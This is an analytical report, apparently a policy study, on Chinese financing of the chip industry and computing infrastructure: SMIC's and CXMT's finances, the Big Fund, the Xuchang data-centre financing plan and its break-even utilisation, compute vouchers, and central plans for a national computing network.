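The 2022 figures are from TechInsights' *SMIC Reports 2022 Third Quarter Results*, the late 2025 figures from KrASIA, and the 2026 figures from 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). The margin was even lower in the second quarter of 2024, at 13.9%, according to company results that Nomad76 reposted in *SMIC Reports 2024 Third Quarter Results*.

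SMIC used more of its capacity at the end of 2025 than in the 2022 quarter, but its margin was half as high. Management said the main cause was depreciation of new production lines. Depreciation and amortisation (a similar charge for assets such as licences) came to $1.07 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or 43% of revenue. SMIC's average price per wafer also fell 3% in 2025, according to The Standard.

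By the third quarter of 2026 the charge had grown to $1.27 billion, but revenue had grown faster, to $3.19 billion, so the charge fell as a share of revenue, to 40%. SMIC expects its margin to slip to 26–28% in the fourth quarter. It already uses 97.3% of its capacity, so it can't spread its fixed costs over many more wafers.

SMIC was profitable throughout the expansion. Its net profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $203 million, down 24.9% from a year earlier (Caixin Global, 2026). State investors have therefore mainly helped SMIC expand faster than its own profits would have allowed.

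They did this partly by buying shares in SMIC itself. The second phase's largest investment was $1.5 billion in the company. State investors also became part-owners of individual factories, paying some of the construction cost and taking a share of the profits or losses. In the third quarter of 2026, 34% of the group's profit still belonged to other shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries.

In June 2026 SMIC bought out one group of these investors. It issued 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, to five shareholders in exchange for their 49% of its Beijing subsidiary, according to Cao (2026), in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*. The Big Fund, one of the five, swapped a stake in an unlisted factory company, which few buyers would want, for shares that trade on the Shanghai exchange.

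The value of such shares can change quickly. At SMIC's closing price on 9 July, the 547 million shares were worth about 95 billion yuan. By 12 November their value had fallen by more than a third, to about 61 billion, though the share price was still well above the deal price.

SMIC may also need outside money for some time. Its operations brought in $1.18 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the $1.09 billion it spent on its own plants and machines. But it also put $1.31 billion into associated companies, which it did not name, and its net debt rose from $162 million to $1.5 billion.

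### CXMT's ten years to a profit

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. When the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming planned the company in 2016, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominated the market. Private investors considered the project too risky, according to Cao's *How China's 'Hefei model' spawned a chipmaker's multibillion-dollar IPO plan*.

Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, agreed to pay most of the cost. A city investment company put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first stage, and Zhu's chip-design company supplied the rest. The first production line started in 2018, and 投资界's *合肥国资赚回10000亿* (2026) describes a period of low yields, heavy losses and departing staff. Zhu promised to take no salary or bonus until CXMT made a profit.

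That took until 2025. The profit figures in the table are from Yicai Global's *Chipmaker CXMT Is Cleared for Chinese Mainland's Biggest IPO in Four Years* and 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026). Annual revenue and margins are from Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, except the 2026 margin, which is from 박 (2026), *중 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

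| Period | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1.2 billion | −16.3 billion yuan | −113% |
| 2024 | about $3.3 billion | −7.1 billion yuan | −4.7% |
| 2025 | about $8.6 billion | +1.9 billion yuan | 37.8% |
| January–September 2026 | about $40 billion | +132.0 billion yuan | 89.5% (third quarter) |

A gross margin of −113% means CXMT spent 213 yuan making chips for every 100 yuan of sales. Even after its first profitable year, it had a cumulative net loss of about 36.65 billion yuan. Hefei's investment companies sold no shares during this time, though their percentage stake fell as other investors joined. Most of the later investors were also state-owned, but Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also invested.

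CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026 and raised at least $8.6 billion at 8.66 yuan per share, according to Fortune (2026). Its shares closed that day at 49 yuan. Hefei had invested about 24.8 billion yuan over ten years, and its remaining 33.1% stake was now worth more than 1 trillion yuan, according to 长安街知事's *合肥国资，赚了万亿* (2026). The Big Fund's stake, after allowing for the new shares, was worth about 258 billion yuan, more than the total capital of the fund phase that bought it.

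The first-day price is a poor guide to what Hefei could collect, because only 6.73% of CXMT's shares could trade at first. Tom's Hardware reported analysts' valuations from 14.90 to 116 yuan per share. At 14.90 yuan, Hefei's 22.1 billion shares would be worth about 330 billion yuan. Even at the issue price, they would be worth about 192 billion, nearly eight times what the city invested.

Most of the sudden profit came from higher prices. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's average price rose by about 57% from the previous quarter, while its memory shipments rose by 11%. AI data centres had helped cause a worldwide memory shortage, and every large producer benefited. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT still spends over 30% more than its main rivals to make the same amount of DDR5, a current type of memory. If prices fall, its margin will probably fall further than theirs.

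However, CXMT had made progress before the biggest price rises. Its share of the world DRAM market by revenue rose from 3% to 8% during 2025, and it had expected to become profitable in 2026 or 2027. The boom made it profitable sooner and made the profit far larger. Hefei was lucky with the timing, but it benefited only because it had kept paying for the factory in 2023, when a private owner might well have closed it.

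Hefei's investment in CXMT is a limited guide for other cities because it is one of the most successful any Chinese city has made. An investor quoted in Caijing's *谁在托举长鑫？* (2026) warns that places without a suitable industry, staff and expertise could end up duplicating each other's projects. An investment banker told the magazine that few local governments can keep doing the same thing for ten years. Officials change posts every three to five years, so Hefei's would have turned over at least twice before CXMT made a profit.

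### Failures and prosecutions

Local officials in Wuhan backed a chip factory that, unlike CXMT, never reached even low-yield production. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, announced plans to invest about 128 billion yuan in advanced chips. It ran out of money before it could sell any, and a district government took it over in late 2020. The company laid off its remaining staff in 2021. Tolerating more losses would have done little to help because the project had neither working technology nor an owner with enough capital.

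Tsinghua Unigroup, the state-linked technology group that was then YMTC's parent, had borrowed heavily to buy and build chip businesses. It failed to repay a 1.3-billion-yuan bond in November 2020, and new owners took it over in 2022 through a court-supervised restructuring. YMTC kept operating. The Big Fund and other state investors held YMTC shares directly and, unlike Unigroup's bondholders, could not demand repayment.

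In July 2022 anti-corruption investigators announced that they were investigating both Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's president, and a former head of the company that managed the fund's investments. In 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption and related crimes.

Beijing nonetheless launched the fund's third phase less than two years after the investigation of Ding began, with slightly more capital than the first two phases combined. The third phase now invests through several specialised vehicles, with Huaxin Dingxin leading on packaging and Guotou Jixin on equipment and materials. It is unclear whether the prosecutions led to this division of work.

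### Why weak chipmakers are slow to merge

If many local governments finance similar chip companies, mergers could put the best engineers and machines to better use. Caixin argued in July 2025 that such mergers stall because local state investors refuse to record losses.

Suppose a city paid 1 billion yuan for a stake in a chipmaker, and a larger rival now offers 400 million. If the city sells, it records a loss of 600 million yuan that an official has to explain, whereas if it refuses, it can often keep the stake on its books at close to the old value. It is therefore sensible for the official to wait, even if the company will be worth less next year. Meanwhile, the company may cut its prices to win orders, which also weakens stronger competitors.

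One remedy would be to protect officials who accept a fair price for a failed investment made in good faith. Zhou Chunsheng, a finance professor, told Caijing that no official will take risks with state money if they have too little protection, but that too much encourages them to be careless. Tian Lihui, another finance scholar, warned of local governments that keep investing and never sell because they have no exit plan.

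SMIC's purchase of the rest of its Beijing subsidiary shows that state investors will agree to a merger on attractive terms. They received shares in a larger company whose factories were almost full, and the deal was completed less than a year after it was proposed. A merger between two struggling companies owned by rival cities would be much harder, since at least one city would probably have to accept a low price.

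### The package reported in December 2025

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials were considering 200–500 billion yuan of new financial support for the chip industry, according to Trivium China's *China reportedly considering tremendously large chip support package* (2025). The upper figure is larger than the capital of any phase of the Big Fund.

It is unclear whether Beijing approved the package. TrendForce's August 2026 review of the Big Fund does not mention it. Chipmakers raised some of their new money in 2026 on the stock market, as CXMT did through its listing, and some from state-owned insurers. China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a new 5 billion yuan chip fund, according to *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026). Insurers are suited to slow investments because they hold premiums for many years,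 but they owe that money to their policyholders.

High profits reduce the need for a rescue package. TrendForce expects the stock market to become an important source of money for CXMT, which previously relied mainly on state investors and financial institutions. Younger companies that build chip-making machines or AI processors may still need state funds.

### What the money has done for AI chips

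By late 2026 the Big Fund had helped to build an industry that earns a lot from the AI boom, but the fund's effect on China's supply of AI chips is harder to measure. The official figures for national computing capacity count all installed chips, without separating Chinese chips from foreign ones.

SMIC divides its wafer revenue into phones, computers, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industry and cars, so its accounts do not show how much comes from AI. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the strong third quarter of 2026 to demand for AI-related chips. His examples were power-management chips, specialised memory and controllers, which AI servers need but which do not perform the main calculations.

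An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data. Wang and colleagues think the shortage of HBM constrains Chinese AI computing, and they estimate how much of CXMT's capacity will go to HBM.

| End of year | CXMT's total capacity (wafers a month) | Capacity for HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
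| 2026 (forecast) | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 (forecast) | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

*長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼* (陳, 2026) reports that in October 2026 CXMT planned to start mass-producing HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Samsung and SK Hynix were by then expanding supply of the next generation, HBM4. CXMT's listing documents did not include an HBM project among the uses for the money to be raised.

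CXMT has a commercial reason to move slowly into HBM. During the 2026 shortage, ordinary memory had higher margins than HBM, so moving wafers to HBM was likely to reduce CXMT's profit. The forecasts in the table assume that the government will press the company to switch anyway. Hefei and the Big Fund would bear part of the cost as shareholders, while the benefit would go mainly to companies that make and use AI chips.

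## Local data-centre projects: how one is financed and why it can lose money

Chinese cities, counties and even towns build computing centres, often through companies they own. A project can combine a government bond, a bank loan and the company's own money, and the company repays the debt with rent from servers or rack space. The debt may run for 10 or 15 years, but the equipment ages much faster, and rents can fall at any time.

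### One centre, from proposal to opening

Xuchang, a city in the central province of Henan, planned an edge cloud computing centre with 600 racks, costing 610 million yuan and due to open in mid-2025. The city's finance bureau published the full financing plan (许昌市财政局, 2025). Most of the servers are ordinary, but the financial calculation is the same for a centre full of AI chips.

A company owned by the finance bureau through a parent company proposed the project, and a district planning bureau approved it in 2023. The company does much the same job as a local government financing vehicle, but according to the plan it is not one of the vehicles that still have hidden debts to clear, so it can receive money from special-purpose bonds.

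| Source of money | Million yuan | Share | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose bonds | 384.6 | 63% | Mostly 15 years at 2.2–2.5% |
| Postal Savings Bank loan | 120.0 | 20% | 10 years at about 4% |
| The company's own funds | 105.4 | 17% | |

Henan province issues the bonds, and Xuchang's finance bureau releases the money as construction advances. Once the centre opens, the company pays its income to the bureau, which forwards the repayments to the province.

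About 27 million yuan of the bond money came from bonds the province had sold in 2018 and 2020 for other purposes. Most of that was due for repayment in September 2025, three months after the planned opening, so the company expected to put in another 35 million yuan of its own to get through the first year. The new bonds require no repayment of principal until the sixth year, and 75% of it falls due in years 11 to 15, when the original servers will be more than ten years old.

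Special-purpose bonds may only finance projects that benefit the public and earn some income. The plan claims the centre will reduce youth unemployment, but it will employ only 19 people, which works out at 32 million yuan per job.

The building costs 41 million yuan, and the racks, power supply and cooling cost another 111 million. Most of the budget, 440 million, goes on cloud servers, storage, software and related services. Only 11.5 million of that buys AI servers, ten with eight Nvidia V100 chips each and ten with eight T4s each. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017 and the T4 in 2018.

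Newer local centres often use Chinese chips. *为民营经济插上“算力翅膀”* (章婉丽, 2026) reports that the first phase of the main centre in Taizhou, on the Zhejiang coast, runs on chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon. A local owner doesn't need to assemble the system itself. For example, a tender from Shenzhen's Longgang district requires one supplier to deliver AI servers, ordinary servers and switches, install them and maintain them for three years.

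### Local funds and private partners

Some cities also use investment funds. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, set up a 2-billion-yuan guidance fund and had paid out 1.085 billion yuan by June 2026, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according to *九江加速算电协同深度融合* (张璐璐 and 徐午馨, 2026). The city has the province's first intelligent computing centre, the Poyang Lake centre. The article credits cheap, clean power with attracting more than a hundred AI companies, but gives no figures for the centre's income or use.

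Private companies can buy the servers and rent them out. Hongjing Technology, a listed company that used to rely on "smart city" contracts, earned 91% of its revenue from computing services in the first half of 2025. Its gross margin on these services fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 11.75%, according to its accountants, 华兴会计师事务所 (2025). If the company's prices fell by 12% and its costs stayed the same, it would have no gross margin left.

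State companies sometimes buy out private data-centre owners. Huasheng, a textile company controlled by a Hunan provincial state group, lost 49 million yuan in 2024 and then agreed to buy 97.4% of Yixin Technology, a private data-centre operator. 西部证券 (2026), the securities firm advising Huasheng, writes that some of Yixin's financial investors wanted to sell. Yixin began building a centre in the small Hunan city of Zixing in August 2022, and by June 2025 it had spent 77 million of an expected 177 million yuan. Huasheng and Yixin together had only 142 million yuan of cash, so Huasheng hoped that local state investors, or funds run by its sister companies, would help pay for new centres.

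### Who is supposed to rent the servers

The Xuchang company plans to rent 500 racks to customers who bring their own servers, at 8,700 yuan per rack per month. It will fill the other 100 with its own servers and sell cloud services on them for 1.9 million yuan per rack per year. If all the capacity were sold for a full year, rack rentals would bring in 52.2 million yuan and cloud services 190 million.

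Demand for the racks looks fairly solid. The local branch of China Mobile agreed to take 300 at the planned price, and a software company from Fujian agreed to take 100. The planned price is close to what a large internet company pays in Beijing. According to a filing carried by 中国证券报 (2026), a commercial data centre in Beijing's Fangshan district charges about 272 yuan per ampere per month before tax. At 220 volts, that is roughly 9,900 yuan a month for a rack of the size planned in Xuchang.

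The Beijing operator took much less risk because an internet company reserved the entire centre early in its construction, on a ten-year contract with a fixed price for the first eight years.

Xuchang's cloud business has nothing comparable, although it accounts for 78% of the possible income. Two companies had signed letters of intent. The cloud's price was about 30% below the average of eight Alibaba Cloud list prices, so customers would have to choose a new, city-owned cloud over a market leader for a moderate discount.

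The income forecast also looks high next to results elsewhere. Data centres in Qingdao, a large port city, earned just over 2.1 billion yuan in 2025 from about 65,000 standard racks (王明明, 2026, *筑牢算力底座 赋能千行百业*). Chinese statistics usually count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so Qingdao's centres earned about 13,000 yuan per kilowatt, while the Xuchang company expects 45,000. Qingdao's average may include centres that mainly serve their owners and charge little, but that may not explain such a large gap.

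### How full the centre has to be

The break-even utilisation is the share of capacity that customers must rent for the centre to cover all its costs:

**break-even utilisation = (annual depreciation + interest + operating cost) ÷ income from renting everything all year**

These are the Xuchang plan's figures for the third year of operation, before tax.

| | Million yuan a year |
|---|---|
| Depreciation | 38.6 |
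| Interest | 12.1 |
| Upkeep of equipment and cloud services | 132.8 |
| Electricity and water | 15.3 |
| Staff, repairs and other costs | 2.2 |
| **Total cost** | **201.0** |
| **Income if customers rented everything** | **242.2** |

The project breaks even at 83% utilisation (201.0 / 242.2). The company expects to rent out 70% of capacity in the first year, 80% in the second and 90% from then on. On that schedule, it would lose 29.5 million yuan in the first year and 6.1 million in the second, then make 17 million in the third.

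Yixin's centres filled up much more slowly, with a rack-up rate of 37.6% in 2023, 55.5% in 2024 and 66.3% in the first half of 2025. If Xuchang stayed at 66.3%, it would lose about 40 million yuan a year. Even in Qingdao the rate is only 76%. CAICT wrote in November 2025 that the use of AI computing centres varies widely, and that those led by local governments and state investment companies in particular need to deliver more.

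The key figure in a bond application is the coverage ratio, which is a project's expected net income divided by the principal and interest it owes. Xuchang expects net income of 793 million yuan over 14 years against 634 million of principal and interest, a ratio of 1.25. A lasting revenue shortfall of about 7% would wipe out that margin, even allowing for lower profit tax.

Two of the plan's cost assumptions are also doubtful. The depreciation figure matches a 15-year life for all assets, which is far too long for servers. But the plan also sets yearly upkeep at 30% of the cloud budget, which seems high unless it covers replacing some equipment. If the cloud equipment lasted five years and upkeep cost 10% of that budget, the project would break even at 70% utilisation.

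### What happens if rents halve

The table applies the formula to both sets of assumptions. Above 100%, the centre loses money even when customers rent everything.

| Situation | Plan's assumptions | Five-year equipment, 10% upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Planned rents, all costs | 83% | 70% |
| Rents halve, all costs | 166% | 139% |
| Rents halve, but a voucher pays 20% of each bill | 133% | 112% |
| Planned rents, running costs only | 62% | 26% |
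| Rents halve, running costs only | 124% | 52% |

If rents halve, the centre cannot cover all its costs under either set of assumptions. More customers would reduce the loss but could not eliminate it.

Cheaper electricity would help very little. China began offering electricity discounts of up to 50% in November 2025 to data centres that use Chinese chips, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. But halving Xuchang's electricity bill would lower its break-even utilisation by only three percentage points.

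### Compute vouchers

Many cities use compute vouchers (算力券) to help centres find customers. A voucher pays part of a company's bill for rented computing capacity. Chinese governments introduced them in 2023, and the terms vary widely.

| City | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Hohhot | 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers, plus 20 million for AI-model vouchers |
| Qingdao | Up to 20% of what a company has paid for computing, to a maximum of 1 million yuan; up to 5 million for developers of large models |
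| Xiamen | Up to 60%, under a combined scheme of compute and model vouchers |
| Zhengzhou | Reportedly free vouchers for local technology companies at one new centre |

The Hohhot figures are from 廉 (2026), and those for Xiamen from 章家钰 (2026), in *算力风起 万象蓬勃*. The Zhengzhou scheme appears in Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*

If customers will pay only half of the Xuchang centre's planned rent themselves, a 20% voucher lets the operator charge 62.5% of the planned rent, with the city paying the extra 12.5 percentage points. The centre would still lose money when full. If customers rented 90% of it, the vouchers would cost the city about 27 million yuan a year.

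A 60% voucher would make the centre profitable, because the operator could then charge 125% of the planned rent. But the city would pay 75% of the planned rent and the customer only 50%. If the city also owns the centre, most of this income is its own money.

Vouchers make more sense when they bring in customers who would not otherwise rent computing power. Installed servers cost little extra to run, so a small subsidy can put idle ones to use. It can also help a start-up test a product it could not otherwise afford to develop.

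The budgets are small, however. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, planned 90 technology projects in 2026 with a total investment of 200 billion yuan. At Qingdao's rate of 20%, Hohhot's budget of 50 million yuan would support 250 million yuan of bills, about what the Xuchang centre alone is meant to earn when full. Hohhot also has a 3-billion-yuan fund for computing, AI and data. It aims to raise its computing capacity from 125 to 400 EFLOPS in 2026, though Lian, whose article is generally enthusiastic, concedes that the city still needs to make better use of the capacity it has.

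Vouchers can also work against poorer regions. The Strategist reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than western cities such as Kunming, which gives customers one more reason to stay near the big markets.

### Why loss-making centres stay open

Once a centre has opened, its owner has already spent the construction money and still owes the interest, whether or not the centre keeps running. Closing saves only the running costs, so staying open is cheaper as long as rents cover them.

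Take the version with five-year equipment and 10% upkeep, and suppose that rents halve and customers rent 60% of capacity.

| Million yuan a year | Stay open | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Rental income | 72.7 | 0 |
| Running costs | −62.4 | 0 |
| Depreciation and interest | −106.4 | −106.4 |
| **Loss** | **−96.1** | **−106.4** |

The centre loses 96 million yuan a year, but closing it would add 10 million to that loss. This comparison depends heavily on the upkeep estimate. If upkeep cost as much as the plan assumes, running costs would be 150 million yuan, and the owner would do better to close the centre or cut back sharply.

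A centre full of AI chips has even more reason to stay open, because the chips make up so much of the cost. In ChinaTalk's estimates for a large site with Huawei systems, electricity and staff account for only 5.5% of the total cost over three years. If rents were high enough to cover all the site's costs at 70% utilisation, it could pay for electricity and staff at about 4% utilisation, or about 8% if rents then halved. Repairs would raise these figures, but an owner could still have good reason to run a nearly empty centre.

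Accepting any rent above running costs is sensible for each data-centre owner, but it's bad for the market as a whole because it pushes down rents for competitors, including those that might otherwise have made a profit.

Some writers see a long-term benefit in keeping the centres open. Sixth Tone compares them to the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid during the internet boom of the 1990s. By some estimates, 85–95% of those cables sat unused for years, but they later gave companies such as Google and Netflix cheap capacity. The comparison works for buildings and power connections, which last for decades, but much less well for AI chips. Once these wear out or become obsolete, the owner has to decide whether to spend more, and past spending is no reason to do so.

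### Why officials build

Local officials have targets for how much computing capacity to install, and they can meet these targets by installing chips even if nobody rents them. Lower levels of government wrote their own plans alongside the national targets for 2023 to 2025. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, issued a three-year plan in August 2025 to carry out two city plans. In Shenzhen, Longgang district's tender for AI servers cites the city's AI action plan and the needs of "potential" customers.

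Construction also adds to a region's investment and GDP immediately, while losses appear later. CAICT argued in September 2025 that expanding computing capacity had significantly raised China's GDP. But part of that link is automatic, because building a data centre counts towards GDP whether or not the centre is useful.

The repayment schedule suits officials who change posts every three to five years. Whoever approved the Xuchang centre in 2023 will probably have moved on before the first principal payment on the new bonds, and almost certainly before the large ones. According to The Strategist, President Xi Jinping has asked whether every province really has to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and has warned officials against investing hastily and leaving before the debts come due.

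The fall in land income adds to the pressure, because local governments now need projects that can attract bonds and bank loans instead. A data centre can attract this funding, but it doesn't replace the lost income. Land accounts for only 1.86 million yuan, or 0.3%, of the Xuchang project's budget. The city is counting on rents and on taxes from technology companies that might move there.

A centre that loses money can still be worthwhile if local businesses gain more than it loses, as with a road that charges no toll. In Taizhou, 60 private companies have adapted AI models to run at the city's centre. 章婉丽 reports that mould makers there have cut design time from three days to half a day with the help of computing power, but does not report what the companies pay or whether they could have rented the same capacity elsewhere for less.

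### What is known about Guizhou and Shaanxi

Guizhou and Shaanxi often serve as examples of provinces that overbuilt. The Strategist writes that Guizhou has not made a profit on its data centres despite heavy subsidies. As evidence, it cites the province's debts, corruption in its big-data industry and its rank of 22nd among provincial economies.

The article doesn't show that Guizhou's data centres lost money, because it doesn't give the revenue and cost figures needed to tell. The province's GDP ranking depends on its population and all its industries. Technology companies, telecom carriers and local governments also each have their own data-centre accounts, so a company can profit from cheap power and subsidies while the government that provides them loses money.

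Shaanxi, in the northwest, built 22 large data centres and three big-data parks with the help of "millions of yuan in subsidies". It was not a hub in the national programme to move data centres west, but hoped to become one. If each centre cost as much as the modest one in Xuchang, the 22 would have cost more than 13 billion yuan. Subsidies in the millions would be a tiny part of that, so the owners and their lenders probably carried most of the risk.

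### Counties and towns join in

Companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone, and the rush drew in speculators. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that by 2026 some major cities were losing new investment to counties and towns.

Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang that borders Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan data centre. This phase has a reported capacity of 15 EFLOPS, which a second phase would double. Hunan, a province of about 65 million people, reported less than that for all its centres in December 2025, at 13 EFLOPS, although the two figures may be for different levels of numerical precision.

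Jiashan may have an advantage over remote western sites because it is next to one of the largest markets in China. Shatian, a coastal town in the manufacturing city of Dongguan, is also close to many potential customers. In July 2026 the authorities announced a plan to invest 100 billion yuan in a computing park on a barren island there by 2030. That is half the value of all the technology projects Hohhot planned for 2026, and about 160 times the cost of the Xuchang centre.

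## State telecom carriers and central-government debt

A city that builds a computing centre has to repay its loans from the rent the centre earns or from an already stretched local budget. The central government can repay its debt from national taxes, and the state telecom carriers can use the phone and broadband bills that most of the country pays. Both sources of funding became more important to Beijing's plans for AI computing in 2026, although Beijing has not decided how much it will provide itself.

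### The draft plan of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting it. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centres and link them into one network by 2028.

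Most of the money would come from central-government borrowing, including ultra-long special treasury bonds, and from state funds that invest in strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips.

This was a draft. The sources said discussions were at an early stage and details could change. The NDRC, the finance ministry and the two carriers did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

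A day later, Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had used the same number in January 2025, when they projected that new guidelines for national data infrastructure would lead to about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. But that projection covered investment from all sources, while the draft that Bloomberg described relies mainly on state money and leaves out spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. If Bloomberg's sources were right, the state was now planning to pay for most of the investment itself.

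The plan would cost 400 billion yuan a year if spread evenly. That is slightly more than the 388 billion yuan the central government itself spent on science and technology in 2025, according to the finance ministry's budget report, MOF (2026). It is also half of the 800 billion yuan that special treasury bonds raised for all strategic projects in 2026. Beijing would have to issue more bonds, cut other projects or find much of the money elsewhere.

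State investment funds could not easily fill the gap. China's government guidance funds contributed 398 billion yuan in total in 2025, up 73% from 2024, according to Southwest Securities' *政策性金融的“多渠引水”之道* (2026). They also have many other industries to support.

### What the 80% quota would do

Bloomberg does not specify whether the 80% refers to money, chips or computing capacity. ChinaTalk estimates that AI hardware makes up about 63% of the cost of building and equipping a site with Huawei systems. At that rate, the plan would include about 1.27 trillion yuan of hardware. If the 80% refers to money, the quota would reserve about 1 trillion yuan of that for Chinese suppliers. This is more than the combined capital of the Big Fund's three phases, and chipmakers would receive it as sales revenue.

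The quota could make the data centres worse investments, because their operators could not always choose the chips that gave the most computing power for the money. The quota would matter less if foreign chips were unavailable anyway. The US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, but deliveries had not begun when Bloomberg published its report.

Nine types of Chinese chip passed a government security review in May 2026, which allowed wider use in sensitive industries. By July, a site in Zhengzhou was already running 60,000 Chinese chips, according to an NDRC spokesperson quoted by 刘 (2026) in *"十五五"算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*. A quota could still slow construction if Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, which is a serious possibility because high-bandwidth memory is in short supply.

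### What Beijing has adopted

Beijing has adopted the idea of a national computing network, but not the 2 trillion yuan plan as Bloomberg described it. The network is one of 109 major projects in the five-year plan for 2026–2030, according to Economic Information Daily's *加快万亿级算力网建设 夯实智能经济新底座* (2026). In April 2026 the leadership made it one of the "Six Networks", an infrastructure programme that also covers water, power grids, telecoms, logistics and underground pipes.

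Officials have since put much more emphasis on companies' money than Bloomberg's sources did.

| Date (2026) | What officials announced |
|---|---|
| 22 May | The NDRC would combine government funds, policy-bank money and private investment for the Six Networks |
| 18 June | Market forces would play "the decisive role" in building the computing network |
| 31 July | The network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, mainly from companies |
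| 25 August | The NDRC met to refine funding, tax and pricing policies for the Six Networks |
| October | A national plan for information technology called for faster construction of the network |

The May statement is from Xu's *Advancing Major Project Construction, Accelerating Implementation of "AI Plus"* (2026), the June statement is from China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), and the July statement is from Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026) covers the August meeting, and Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026) covers the October plan.

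None of these announcements adopts the 2 trillion yuan figure, the reliance on central debt or the 80% quota. In August, according to Caixin, the NDRC was still working out how to finance the Six Networks as a whole, which it expects to attract 25 trillion yuan over five years.

According to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026), government bonds and policy banks are likely to pay for most of the flood defences and water diversion, which earn little. Companies are likely to make most of the investments in power, telecoms and computing networks, because they can charge customers for these services.

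The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Chinese officials count spending by state-owned companies as "enterprise investment". If China Mobile buys servers with its own money, officials can call this market-led investment even though the state controls the company. The state could also provide 2 trillion of the 4 trillion yuan, but it would be hard to describe the network as relying mainly on companies if the treasury borrowed most of that 2 trillion.

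The 4 trillion yuan figure is uncertain. Liu attributes it to calculations by "relevant institutions", which the NDRC did not name. It is also higher than the industry ministry's projection of 3.8 trillion yuan for all information infrastructure over the same period, so the two agencies must be counting different things.

### Who repays each kind of debt

If a project financed by a local special-purpose bond earns too little, the local government has to cover the shortfall. The central government is responsible for repaying ultra-long special treasury bonds however the projects perform, so a city whose computing centre receives money from them has much less debt of its own if the centre fails.

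Computing projects have been able to compete for this money since at least May 2025, when the National Data Administration announced that it would make full use of the bonds for data infrastructure, including computing facilities, according to The Star's *China earmarks special bonds for data infrastructure*. The administration gave priority to basic, long-term projects that benefit the public.

In 2025 the bonds provided 800 billion yuan for 1,459 major projects, according to the NDRC's annual report to the legislature, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026). The average was about 550 million yuan per project, slightly less than the Xuchang computing centre cost. Spread this way, the money could not build a national network of the largest sites, though it would help many medium-sized ones.

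The 500-billion-yuan policy-bank instrument of 2025 helps project owners who have too little capital to get a bank loan. Banks usually want the owner to put in some capital before they lend the rest, and the policy banks provide part of what is missing. China Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects* reports that the instrument supported more than 2,300 projects with a total cost of about 7 trillion yuan, so the policy banks paid for about 7% of that cost.

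A hypothetical data centre costs 1 billion yuan, and commercial lenders will provide 800 million if the owner can find the other 200 million. The owner has only 130 million, so a policy bank adds 70 million and the project can go ahead. If the centre then fails, the policy bank can lose 70 million yuan and the commercial lenders up to 800 million. The 70 million of central money has made possible 800 million of debt that the central government does not formally owe.

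Beijing raised its policy-backed financing tool to 800 billion yuan for 2026, Caixin's *China to Expand Policy-Backed Financing Tool to Boost Investment* (2026) reported in March. The policy banks began paying out the money around the start of September. Du (2026) writes in *China Starts Deploying USD119.3 Billion Through New Financing Tool* that it could support about 10 trillion yuan of total investment. An early payment of 300 million yuan went to a pumped-storage power station in Zhejiang, so computing has to compete with other infrastructure for this money too.

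| Source of money | Who owes the lenders | Who loses if the computing centre fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-long special treasury bond | Central government | Mainly the central government |
| Policy-bank instrument | The policy bank, for the money it raised | The policy bank, which the central state owns, and the project's other lenders |
| Local special-purpose bond | The province | The local government |
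| A carrier's own cash | Nobody | The carrier's shareholders, mainly the state |

The central government can afford the interest on a large computing programme. It paid 819 billion yuan in interest in 2025, or 19% of its own spending, according to the Ministry of Finance. Borrowing the full 2 trillion yuan at a hypothetical 2.5% would add 50 billion yuan a year to its interest bill, an increase of about 6%.

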